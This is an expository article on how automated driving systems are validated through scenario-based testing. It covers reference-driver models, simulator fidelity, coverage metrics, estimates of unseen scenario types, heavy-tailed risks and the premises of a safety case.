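Myers and Saigol object to reference drivers more generally, because a regulator would have to write driving software and then prove that it was good enough. If the ADS had to match that software in every scenario, developers might also have to copy its decisions. Waymo's grouping avoids much of the second problem.

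A human standard may also be too low for a machine that reacts faster than a person. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that, according to Regulation 157, an ADS can prevent some of the crashes that a competent human cannot. An assessor who stops after classifying such a crash as "unpreventable" would not check whether the ADS should have prevented it. The EU formula, however, requires faster reactions than a human's, since it allows only 0.1 seconds before braking.

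These tests focus on the response to a conflict, but good drivers also prevent conflicts. Myers and Saigol give the example of a driver who avoids stopping on a bend where others cannot see far ahead. If the assessor starts the reference driver at the same speed and position as the ADS, a crash can look unpreventable even when the ADS could have prevented it by approaching more slowly.

The result can also change when engineers reduce a recorded event to a few parameters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises Regulation 157 for assuming particular parameters without further consideration, and compares how the driver models perform in recorded scenarios and in simplified versions of those scenarios. For example, a model may crash in a recorded scenario where the other car brakes while cutting in, but avoid a crash in the simplified version where that car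 keeps a constant speed.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), the EU project BERTHA has developed models intended to reflect the variety of human driving.

### When a simulated verdict can be trusted

A simulator can give the wrong result if its sensors, brakes or delays differ from those of the real car. Waymo builds most of its scenarios from sensor data recorded on a test track, so the software has to handle realistic noise. It also slows each part of the simulated software to the 95th-percentile processing time of the real part.

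Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real car at the same moment, so that the simulation does not overstate its braking. These checks make the simulator more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. They do not cover collisions with other vehicles, which would be too dangerous to stage, and the collision totals can match even when individual simulated outcomes are wrong. By the zero-event formula, up to about 4% of simulated outcomes could be wrong even if all 70 pairs had agreed.

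Results also vary between identical tests. When Waymo ran the whole set about ten times with the same software, the number of collisions in a group usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios. For an average group of about 370 scenarios, 1.5% is five or six collisions, so a group that passes by two collisions might fail the next time.

Engineers can calculate how much a simulator error matters for a given run. In a cut-in at a relative speed of 10 m/s with a TTC of 1.2 seconds, the gap is 12 metres. By the EU formula, the ADS vehicle needs 10.8 metres, so the simulated cars stay 1.2 metres apart. If the real brakes achieve 5 m/s² instead of 6, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres and there is a collision. An extra delay of 0.12 seconds would also cause a collision.

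If the engineers are unsure of several values, they can combine the errors. For example, a standard error of 0.3 m/s² in the deceleration and 0.05 seconds in the delay correspond to 0.42 and 0.50 metres of distance. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.42² + 0.50²), or 0.65 metres. The simulated pass then has about a 4% chance of being a collision in reality. With 3 metres to spare, the chance would be negligible. For more complicated software, engineers can rerun the scenario many times with values drawn from the likely range and count how often the outcome changes.

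An error that affects every run in the same direction can change the verdict on the whole scenario type, even if the chance of error in one run is only 4%. Suppose one simulated cut-in in 100,000 ends in a collision, and another three end with the cars less than a metre apart. If the simulator overstates every gap by one metre, the true collision rate is four in 100,000. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

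Comparing the ADS with a reference driver in the same simulator removes only part of the problem. An error in tyre grip affects both, but an error in the simulated sensors affects only the ADS, since the reference driver does not use them. Engineers learn most from track runs close to the boundary between a pass and a collision, where a small error can change the outcome. In the example above, they could treat every simulated run with less than 1.3 metres to spare, twice the standard error, as undecided until they repeat it on the track with a soft target.

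## How coverage of scenario types is measured

Engineers use "coverage" for at least five different ratios, so a manufacturer's report of 95% test coverage is ambiguous unless it specifies the ratio.

| Coverage of | Ratio | What sets the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | Listed conditions that occur in at least one test ÷ all listed conditions | The description of the ODD |
| Functional scenarios | Scenario types in the catalogue ÷ all scenario types that occur in the ODD | Real traffic, so nobody knows it exactly |
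| A parameter space | Cells that contain at least one test ÷ all cells | The parameter ranges and the width of the intervals |
| Recorded driving, by the catalogue | Recorded time that matches a type in the catalogue ÷ all recorded time | The recordings |
| The catalogue, by the tests | Types with at least one test ÷ all types in the catalogue | The catalogue |

With ten intervals for each of its three parameters, the cut-in has 1,000 cells.

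One set of tests can score high on one ratio and low on another. Suppose the ODD has five road layouts, four kinds of weather and three levels of light, and the catalogue has 40 scenario types. A manufacturer runs 20,000 simulated cut-ins with random parameter values. Together they cover all 12 ODD conditions and practically all 1,000 cells of the cut-in's parameter space, but only one of the 40 scenario types, or 2.5% of the catalogue. Adding one test of each other type raises catalogue coverage to 100%, although each of those 39 types has only one test in its own parameter space. Running more tests does not show whether the catalogue itself is missing a type.

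Coverage of ODD conditions can itself be measured in several ways. Five tests can include all 12 conditions, because none of the three lists (layout, weather and light) has more than five entries. But those five tests cover at most five (8%) of the 60 three-way combinations and at most 15 (32%) of the 47 possible pairs, such as rain at night.

*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulators, takes a weighted average of the coverage of single conditions and the coverage of pairs of conditions. The five tests in this example would score 66% with equal weights but 93% if single conditions had 90% of the weight, so a combined score is hard to interpret without the separate figures.

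BSI's *Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for Level 3 systems and above, also deals with coverage of the system's functional and technical requirements.

Tests that create danger more often may cover a smaller range of situations. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians beside a straight two-lane road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated decision-making produced a larger number of interesting tests but a smaller range of situations. The range was smaller partly because the simulator ended each test as soon as it became interesting.

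### Tags, time and road users

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two conditions for a useful measure of coverage. It must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. The number of miles driven does not qualify because it has no upper limit, nor does the number of failures found, because the total number of failures is unknown.

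Their first metric uses tags, which are labels for details such as "rain" or "lorry nearby". Engineers choose a number *n* of recordings that they want for each combination of tag and scenario type. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of recorded scenarios of type *C* with tag *L*, then

tag coverage = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of types)

The minimum prevents a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another. For example, suppose *n* is 10 and a database has 25 cut-ins in rain, 10 cut-ins in darkness, 4 cases of sudden braking in rain and none in darkness. These count as 10, 10, 4 and 0, so coverage is 24/40, or 60%.

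De Gelder and colleagues tried the metric on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and searched its surroundings for ten scenario types. Their 18 tags gave 180 combinations, and the rarest occurred 12 times, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. Their counts give 97% for *n* = 100 and 88% for *n* = 1,000. The tags describe only the type, position, speed and movement of nearby vehicles, so 100% coverage doesn't show that the data include rain, darkness or roadworks.

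Some combinations cannot occur, such as a cut-in on a road with a single lane. Coverage can reach 100% only if engineers exclude these from the denominator, but engineers who exclude combinations too freely can reach 100% by leaving out the difficult ones.

The other three metrics measure how much of the recorded driving the catalogue describes. Time coverage is the share of time when at least one scenario type is occurring. In the motorway data it was about 75%. The rest of the time, either no vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle nearby. Adding the type "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. A catalogue with only two types, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also reach 100%, but it would be almost useless for choosing tests.

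Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It was lower at greater distances, because the second car ahead in a traffic jam may be close without having a main part in any of the ten scenario types. It dropped further when the researchers included other lanes and vehicles behind. The last metric measures whether each road user is part of a scenario for the whole time they are relevant. For example, a car might be right beside the automated vehicle but become part of a scenario only after moving away.

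False detections raise these three figures and missed detections lower them. Adding rare types to the catalogue increases the share of recorded time it describes but lowers tag coverage, because there are few recordings of those types. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify how much coverage is enough.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes a method that divides an ODD into logical scenarios and measures coverage of each parameter separately. If the relative speed, gap and lateral speed of a cut-in are each divided into ten intervals, ten tests could cover every interval and reach 100%, but they would cover only ten of the 1,000 combinations of intervals, or 1% of the parameter space. The review also covers measures based on the software instead of the traffic, such as neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons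 that the tests activate.

The review distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether each scenario contains all the necessary details. For example, if an ADS responds differently to cars of different colours, a recording that omits a car's colour is incomplete. A database can therefore have full coverage and still lack the details needed to explain a failure.

### Trees and graphs

A computer can work out the possible scenario types from a list of features, as an alternative to using a fixed catalogue. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines each feature as a logical formula that a program can check against a recording. The formulas can include conditions such as "for most of the time".

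In their example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. The researchers vary three features: whether the car turns or goes straight on, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. This gives 2³, or eight, scenario types. One recording covers one of them, so coverage is 12.5%, and the program can list the seven missing types.

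With *n* independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ scenario types, so 20 features give more than a million. Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with only one lane. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for trees and needs more general structures.

Mühlenstädt and Bause describe traffic as a graph. Each road user is a point, and lines between the points show who is ahead, behind, alongside or coming the other way. The researchers drew 18 small graphs for common situations, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at a junction, and used a program to look for these patterns in larger scenes. They searched 17,000 scenes from the Argoverse 2 collection, recorded in six US cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. Overall, the 18 patterns covered 62% of the points.

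| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The 0.3% corresponds to about six simulated scenes. A measure that records only whether a pattern occurs would count this one as covered, whereas comparing frequencies shows that it is 27 times as common in the recordings as in the simulation. Some speeds were also missing within patterns that both data sets contained.

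The 18 patterns leave 38% of the points unexplained, so Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together on a kind of map. Engineers can then look for recorded scenes with no simulated scene nearby, without first naming the situation. But the result depends on what the network treats as similar. Its inputs include speeds, distances and the type of road user, but not the weather or whether a pedestrian is partly hidden.

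### Labelling recordings by machine

All these ratios require someone to label recordings. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene. They had 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles, each 5 to 15 seconds long. Their labels were 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, taken from a US study of human driving.

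A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these and used it to label the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce the larger model's labels from sensor data that the vehicle had already processed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger model.

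SCOUT identified 79% of the conflicts in the 2,000 scenes kept for testing, and 82% of the conflicts it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. The automated tool produced the reference labels, so its errors could affect both scores.

This accuracy may be good enough for common conflicts, but not for deciding whether the data contain a rare one. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and a model wrongly detects it in one in 1,000. In 90,000 scenes, the model would produce about 90 false detections and at most about nine correct ones. The conflict would look well covered unless someone checked the scenes by hand.

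### Waiting for the last type

Coverage of functional scenarios is the hardest ratio to calculate, because its denominator includes scenario types that nobody has seen. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat it as the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one random picture and wants to know how many packets it will take to complete the set. Each packet represents an encounter in traffic, and the picture inside represents its scenario type.

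If there are *N* equally likely types, the average number of encounters needed to see them all is

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

For 100 types, this is about 519. The last type alone takes 100 encounters on average, because only one encounter in 100 brings it.

Scenario types are far from equally likely in real traffic, and the rarest one largely determines how many encounters it takes to observe them all. A type with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter takes 10,000 encounters on average to appear. By the zero-event formula, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/10⁻⁴, or 30,000, encounters.

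Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical unseen type to the known ones and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every type. With a probability of 10⁻⁴ for the unseen type, they needed between 29,966 and 30,312 encounters for three sets of known types, whether the set had six types or 45. A fourth set needed 47,876 because it already contained 15 types that were almost as rare as the unseen one. Lowering the probability to 10⁻⁵ raised the number to at least 299,000 for every set. Three of the four sets were invented, so the results illustrate how the method behaves and are not estimates of how much data a real ODD requires.

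They propose this calculation as a rule for when to stop collecting data. Engineers choose the lowest probability that matters to them, calculate the required number of encounters, and stop if that many encounters have revealed no new types. The required number depends heavily on the chosen probability. With 50,000 encounters, one of their example catalogues is complete at a 99% level for types with a probability of 10⁻⁴, but it would need about 513,000 to reach that level for types with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

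A long run without a new type is stronger evidence than the calculation for one hypothetical type suggests, because it limits the combined probability of all missing types. If engineers fix the catalogue and the next 30,000 independent encounters all fit it, the zero-event formula puts that combined probability at no more than 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence. If recordings keep producing new types, engineers need an estimate that accounts for them.

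### The chance that the next scenario is new

The Good-Turing estimate uses the types that have appeared exactly once. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. If *U*₁ types have appeared once among *n* recorded scenarios, then

chance that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ *U*₁ / *n*

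Suppose 12 types appear only once each in 10,000 scenarios. If we removed one scenario at random, the chance that its type did not appear among the other 9,999 would be 12 in 10,000. The chance that the next scenario is of a new type is therefore about 0.12%. A car that meets 100 scenarios an hour would encounter a new type about every eight hours, and a fleet of 100 such cars would do so about 12 times an hour.

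This is a share of encounters, not of types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions Chao's lower bound, a related method for estimating the number of unseen types. The bound is *U*₁²/(2*U*₂), where *U*₂ is the number of types that have appeared exactly twice. If *U*₂ is six, the estimate is at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen types. A catalogue with 100 known types would then contain at most about 89% of all types, although the known types account for 99.88% of encounters.

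*Blind-Spot Mass* extends the Good-Turing idea to conditions with too few examples, since one recording of a type is hardly enough to test it. In the example, types with at most one recording have a combined probability of about (*U*₁ + 2*U*₂)/*n*, or 0.24%.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/*n*. For 10,000 scenarios, this is an error of about 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate of 0.12%. In that worst case, however, thousands of types would appear only once. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points.

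### When the estimates fail

The Good-Turing estimate, unlike the figure of 519, allows scenario types to differ in frequency. But it assumes that the scenarios are independent, come from the same traffic the vehicle will meet, and are labelled correctly.

Observations in driving data are seldom independent. If a car passes an unusual set of roadworks five times in one afternoon, that scenario type counts as seen five times and drops out of *U*₁, although the car found it in only one place on one day. This makes the estimate too low. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting drives instead of scenarios, so that a type that occurs on only one drive counts as seen once.

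Changes in traffic are harder to correct for. Hauer and colleagues point out that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in the mountains. If the ODD includes both, the estimate from flat country does not apply to the mountains. New vehicles or traffic rules can also make an estimate out of date, even in a place where the fleet has already driven a lot.

Labelling errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If the software mistakes a shadow for an unknown object, it may record a single occurrence of a scenario type that does not exist. If it labels every unfamiliar vehicle as "car", it misses real new types.

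Repeated checking also makes the limit less reliable. A developer who recalculates a 95% limit after each batch of data, and stops once it looks low enough, is likely to stop when random variation has made it too low. If 20 such checks were independent, the chance that at least one limit was wrong would be 64%. Real checks share most of their data, so the chance is smaller but still above 5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit holds throughout testing with the chosen confidence, so developers can check it as often as they like. On synthetic data and recordings of AI coding agents, it was tighter than the limit from a Good-Turing formula meant for a single check. The method can allow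 for a known difference between the test tasks and real use, but not for one that nobody has measured.

Some engineers look for saturation instead. They plot the number of different scenario types found against the amount of data and wait for the curve to flatten. The Good-Turing formula estimates the slope of this curve, so with 12 types seen once in 10,000 scenarios, the next 1,000 would add about one new type. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* notes that nobody knows where the curve will level off, so engineers cannot turn the number of types found into a percentage. The curve can also flatten because the fleet keeps driving the same streets.

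### How finely to divide the types

All these figures depend on how finely engineers divide traffic into types. The table shows an invented example in which three teams classify the same 10,000 recorded scenarios.

| Division | Possible types | Types seen | Types seen once | Coverage | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten basic manoeuvres | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | About 0% |
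| Also by four kinds of weather and three levels of light | 120 | 114 | 12 | 95% | 0.12% |
| Also by five vehicle types and five road layouts | 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 50% | 4% |

The teams have the same evidence. If they kept dividing the scenarios into narrower types until every scenario was unique, the next one would certainly be new. A claim of full coverage is therefore meaningless without the list of types.

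Even when software groups recordings automatically, someone has to choose how it measures similarity. Hauer and colleagues warn that the number of groups depends on this choice, and that the groups may not match situations a person would recognise.

A sensible division separates situations that the ADS might handle differently. For failures, Li, Hays and colleagues suggest counting one as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. By this test, a crash into an articulated bus is new if the developer has only improved braking behind ordinary cars. A cut-in by a red car and a cut-in by a blue car are the same situation unless the software responds to colour. The right division therefore depends on the system, so two manufacturers with the same ODD may need different lists, and their coverage figures would not be comparable.

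### Heavy-tailed surprises

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare types are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of events. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, used two cases to show why this matters. In both, a vehicle encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem that appears.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
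|---|---|---|
| How often each type occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types that appear | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 types, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 fixes improve the vehicle by only 1%. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving the vehicle and fixing its failures. This argument applies only if the real world is heavy-tailed, and the slide that describes it that way has a question mark after the phrase.

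A developer can partly check which case applies by counting the surprises that are the only one of their type. With 100 types, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be. With 100,000 types, about 990 would be, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new type would be 99%. But the developer would need to record many surprises first. Li, Hays and colleagues explain that no useful limit is possible before any data exist, because with a heavy enough tail almost every failure could be of a new kind.

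One reply to Koopman is that a single fix may solve many problems. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane does not need separate fixes for a sofa, a ladder and a fallen tree. If the 100,000 types belonged to 100 equally common families, and one fix solved each family, the second case would become the first. This reply works well for objects that call for the same response, but less well for unusual human behaviour, such as a police officer directing traffic against the lights, where the car has to understand what is happening.

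A long tail of surprises can also carry little total risk. A crash record measures that total without a list of scenario types. Waymo's stable injury record is good evidence that surprises have not caused many injuries in its cities, but it does not show how many types of surprise remain. *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018), a post to a safety engineering mailing list, discusses Koopman's point that very rare events become visible when a fleet grows. The number of surprises then rises even if the risk per mile stays the same.

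Koopman proposes building vehicles that can handle novelty and detect when they have encountered something unexpected, so that they can slow down, stop or request help from a person. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", but wants the industry to take its effectiveness seriously. A remote assistant can help only if the car detects that something is wrong and has time to wait. The software that lost track of the rear half of the articulated bus still had a vehicle ahead to follow, so nothing it detected would have prompted a call for help.

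## What scenario coverage supports in a safety case

Coverage figures are counts of situations, but risk depends on how often those situations occur and how they end. To use scenario tests in a safety case, engineers have to convert the results into an estimate of risk on the road, then argue that the estimate leaves out nothing important.

### Adding up the risk

The earlier sum of crashes over scenario types needs two additions before it can represent the risk of the whole vehicle. One is the severity of the crashes, and the other is a term for the scenario types missing from the catalogue:

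risk per km = *λ*₁*p*₁*s*₁ + *λ*₂*p*₂*s*₂ + … + *λ*ₖ*p*ₖ*s*ₖ + *U*

As before, *λ* is the exposure, now per kilometre, and *p* is the crash probability. *s* is the severity, for example the probability that a crash seriously injures someone, and *U* is the risk from unlisted types. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences in this way and adding the results over the whole ODD.

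The three factors resemble the hazard ratings in ISO 26262, except that a simulated crash probability replaces controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controllability rating assumes an attentive driver. Experts traditionally choose all three ISO 26262 ratings by judgement, whereas de Gelder calculates the three factors from traffic data and simulations.

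The table shows an invented example with only two listed types. It counts crashes and leaves severity aside for now.

| Scenario type | Encounters per km | Crash probability | Crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.02 | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All unlisted types | At most 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² (assumed) | At most 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

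The two listed types together cause 3 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per km. The last row comes from driving. Suppose engineers finalise the catalogue, then record 10 million km in the ODD and find no event outside the catalogue. By the zero-event formula, events of unlisted types then occur at most 3/10⁷ times per km, with 95% confidence. If one in a hundred of these events ended in a crash, the unlisted types could double the total crash rate.

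The engineers could cut the figure in the last row to a tenth by recording 100 million km without an unlisted event. They could also build a vehicle that copes better with unfamiliar situations, as Koopman recommends, so that only one such encounter in a thousand ends in a crash. But they would have to justify that figure for situations nobody has described. One possible test is to hide some known scenario types from the developers and see how the vehicle handles them, although these types may be easier than the ones nobody has thought of.

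Showing directly that a vehicle has at most 6 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per km would take 500 million km without a crash, all on one software version. Using the sum instead takes 10 million recorded km, which another vehicle could have driven, and about 33 million simulated encounters without a crash. However, the manufacturer then has to justify the simulator and the assumed one in a hundred. The engineers must also be sure that their software would have detected an unlisted event, because if it classifies an articulated bus as "vehicle ahead", the catalogue will appear complete even if it doesn't cover articulated buses.

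Severity can change which scenarios take priority. If 5% of cut-in crashes and 30% of pedestrian crashes cause a serious injury, the pedestrian scenario accounts for a third of the listed crashes but three quarters of the serious injuries.

Confidence in the total is lower than confidence in its parts. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex of ISO 21448 gives the rule of adding up the parts' chances of error. If the two crash probabilities and the frequency of unlisted types are all 95% limits, only 85% confidence is guaranteed for the total. With 40 listed types and one unlisted term, 95% confidence in the total requires about 6.7/*p* crash-free tests of each type instead of 3/*p*.

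Exposure also has to come from driving data. Ten million kilometres would contain about 200,000 cut-ins and 10,000 emerging pedestrians, so the counting error would be small. The larger problem is that exposure depends on how the ADS itself drives, which is one of the objections Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise to de Gelder's method in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) contains the same warning about statistics from human driving. An ADS that keeps a long gap to the car ahead may encounter twice as many cut-ins, although each may be less dangerous. Engineers can correct the exposure by counting encounters while the ADS itself drives under supervision.

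### Estimating residual risk with less driving

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario, which they call microscopic, from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk, but claims about residual risk concern the average. Their review covers ten ways to reduce road testing, all meant to support such claims, and uses the running example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason.

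One approach is to derive a limit for a more frequent event from the limit for harm. Suppose the acceptable limit is one injury from false braking per 100 million km. Showing this directly would take 300 million km without an injury. But false braking injures someone only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot avoid a collision and the collision is hard enough. If each of these conditions has a probability of one in ten, given those before it, one false braking in a thousand causes an injury. The manufacturer can therefore accept one false braking per 100,000 km, which takes only 300,000 km without false braking to show.

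The thousandfold saving is only as reliable as the three probabilities. Betschinske and colleagues repeat a warning from Putze and colleagues that the system can influence these probabilities. For example, if the software brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, a car will usually be close behind.

Redundancy similarly reduces the amount of testing needed. If a car misses an obstacle only when two independent sensor channels both miss it, and each does so once in 10,000 cases, both will miss it together once in 100 million. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 much more easily than one in 100 million. But multiplying the rates is wrong if something like heavy rain blinds both channels, so engineers have to show that the channels share no cause of failure.

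Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to actual contact. In the studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, this method gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-event test. The estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that collisions lie at the far end of the same curve as near misses, but a collision caused by a sudden perception failure would not.

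Some apparent reductions in test distance come from accepting more uncertainty. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence, which requires little more than a third of the distance needed for 95%. Sequential tests let engineers check the result as the data come in, and are useful because they need not start again after a failure. At 99% confidence, however, such a test can require less than the zero-event distance only if engineers design it so that a good system would fail the test more than nine times out of ten.

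Betschinske and colleagues found no direct way to convert a set of scenario-based tests into equivalent mileage, and no published threshold for sufficient coverage. They expect some road testing to remain even if researchers solve the other problems, because engineers need driving data to check the coverage.

### The coverage argument

A manufacturer that relies on scenario coverage is making an argument with six premises:

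1. The description of the ODD includes every condition that matters.
2. The catalogue contains the scenario types that occur in the ODD.
3. The tests represent each type.
4. The test verdicts are correct.
5. The results still hold when several situations coincide.
6. The vehicle stays within the ODD in service.

If all six are true, good results support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its ODD. The results may still be useful if one is false, but the claim has to be narrower.

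Manufacturers can base their ODD description on a structured list such as the six PEGASUS layers. VV Methods (2024), or VVM, is the German project that followed PEGASUS and extended its work to city traffic. It modelled the ODD by combining a minimum set of non-overlapping logical scenarios with a parameter database, and it reports a formal proof that engineers can generate a sufficiently complete model. The proof cannot establish that real streets contain nothing outside the model, and Hodge and colleagues note that an ODD specification may not capture every possible scenario. To find gaps, VVM adds a validation step in which engineers try to fit recordings from the target area into the model and look for anything that doesn't fit. This is sensible, but it makes the claim that the ODD description is complete depend on how much the engineers have recorded, and where.

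The evidence for the catalogue is the coverage ratios and the estimates of unseen types from the previous section. Both can look good even if the recordings come from unrepresentative locations, so Neurohr and colleagues want experts to argue explicitly that the locations represent the ODD. Nobody can guarantee that the catalogue is complete, but the safety case requires only that the missing types are rare enough, and the vehicle's response to them safe enough, that *U* stays small.

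Scenarios can also be left out of a catalogue for bad reasons. Neurohr and colleagues observe that dividing traffic into types reduces the testing effort only if some types are then excluded. Each exclusion therefore needs a reason. The French transport ministry's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2022) recommends keeping every generated scenario in the risk analysis, even if the analysts then rate it as implausible or harmless. A reviewer can then see and challenge the decision.

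Op den Camp and de Gelder expect the manufacturer to submit every test for a given requirement, with its result, and to explain how it chose the tests. Because a failure may lie between the tested values, the tests can't show that the vehicle handles every cut-in. They can still support a claim about the share of cut-ins that end in a crash, provided they are sampled at random from a distribution that matches real traffic.

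According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, a test result has no value in a safety case unless the manufacturer has validated the tools behind it, including the scenario database, the sampling method, the track equipment and the simulator. But no practical validation is as accurate as the sum requires. Suppose the simulator does not reveal a fault that causes one crash in a million cut-ins. The true crash probability in the example is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁷, so cut-ins cause 11 times as many crashes as the table shows. Engineers would have to stage about 3 million real cut-ins for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. They can instead check the simulator against common events, such as how hard the car brakes in ordinary cut-ins. If the results agree, the simulator is more credible, but it could still miss a fault that appears only in rare cases.

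**Coinciding situations.** The sum leaves out cases where two types of situation occur at once. In the example, suppose a cut-in and an emerging pedestrian each last for 100 metres of driving. If they occur independently, they will overlap about 4 times per million km (0.02 × 0.001 × 0.2). If one overlap in a thousand ends in a crash, overlaps cause 4 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per km, more than the two types cause separately.

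Engineers can add common combinations to the catalogue as separate types, but VV Methods acknowledges that testing every combination would exceed any realistic budget. For the remaining combinations, the manufacturer needs a reason to believe that the vehicle's responses do not interfere with one another, for example that it always slows down when it has to respond to two road users at once.

**Staying within the ODD.** An operator can keep vehicles inside a mapped area and withdraw them when bad weather is forecast, but fog or black ice may still appear without warning. VV Methods lists better on-board methods for recognising the edge of the ODD among the problems still to solve. If a vehicle does 1% of its driving outside the ODD and crashes 100 times as often there as inside it, its overall crash rate nearly doubles. Tests in which conditions worsen during the trip can show whether the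 vehicle notices and stops safely, so leaving the ODD is another scenario type to cover.

### Scenario tests beside other evidence

Because every premise depends partly on evidence from outside the scenario tests, standards and developers place those tests within a wider safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that the manufacturer has to explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety, and rejects the older practice of only collecting the documents that standards require.

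UL 4600 gives the manufacturer the most freedom, since it prescribes no particular tests or mileage. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe it as a framework for coverage analysis, but it also explicitly addresses risk assessment, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes, and encourages the use of operating experience. A manufacturer could therefore cite its cut-in tests for the probability of a crash in a cut-in, recorded traffic for how often cut-ins occur, and fleet data as a check on the product of the two.

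Under ISO 21448, developers verify the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle with targeted tests of known hazardous scenarios. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploratory drives on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Reviewers then judge all the results together before recommending release, so a manufacturer that passes every test in its catalogue of known scenarios has completed only part of the process.

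Putze and colleagues found that the standard's vocabulary makes its criteria hard to apply quantitatively. The standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines that term. In their example, a car's sensors cannot properly detect sheets of ice on the roof of the lorry ahead. They count the resulting short following distance as a hazard, whereas in the standard's examples the hazards are collisions. Two manufacturers following the standard could therefore count different events and report rates that are not comparable.

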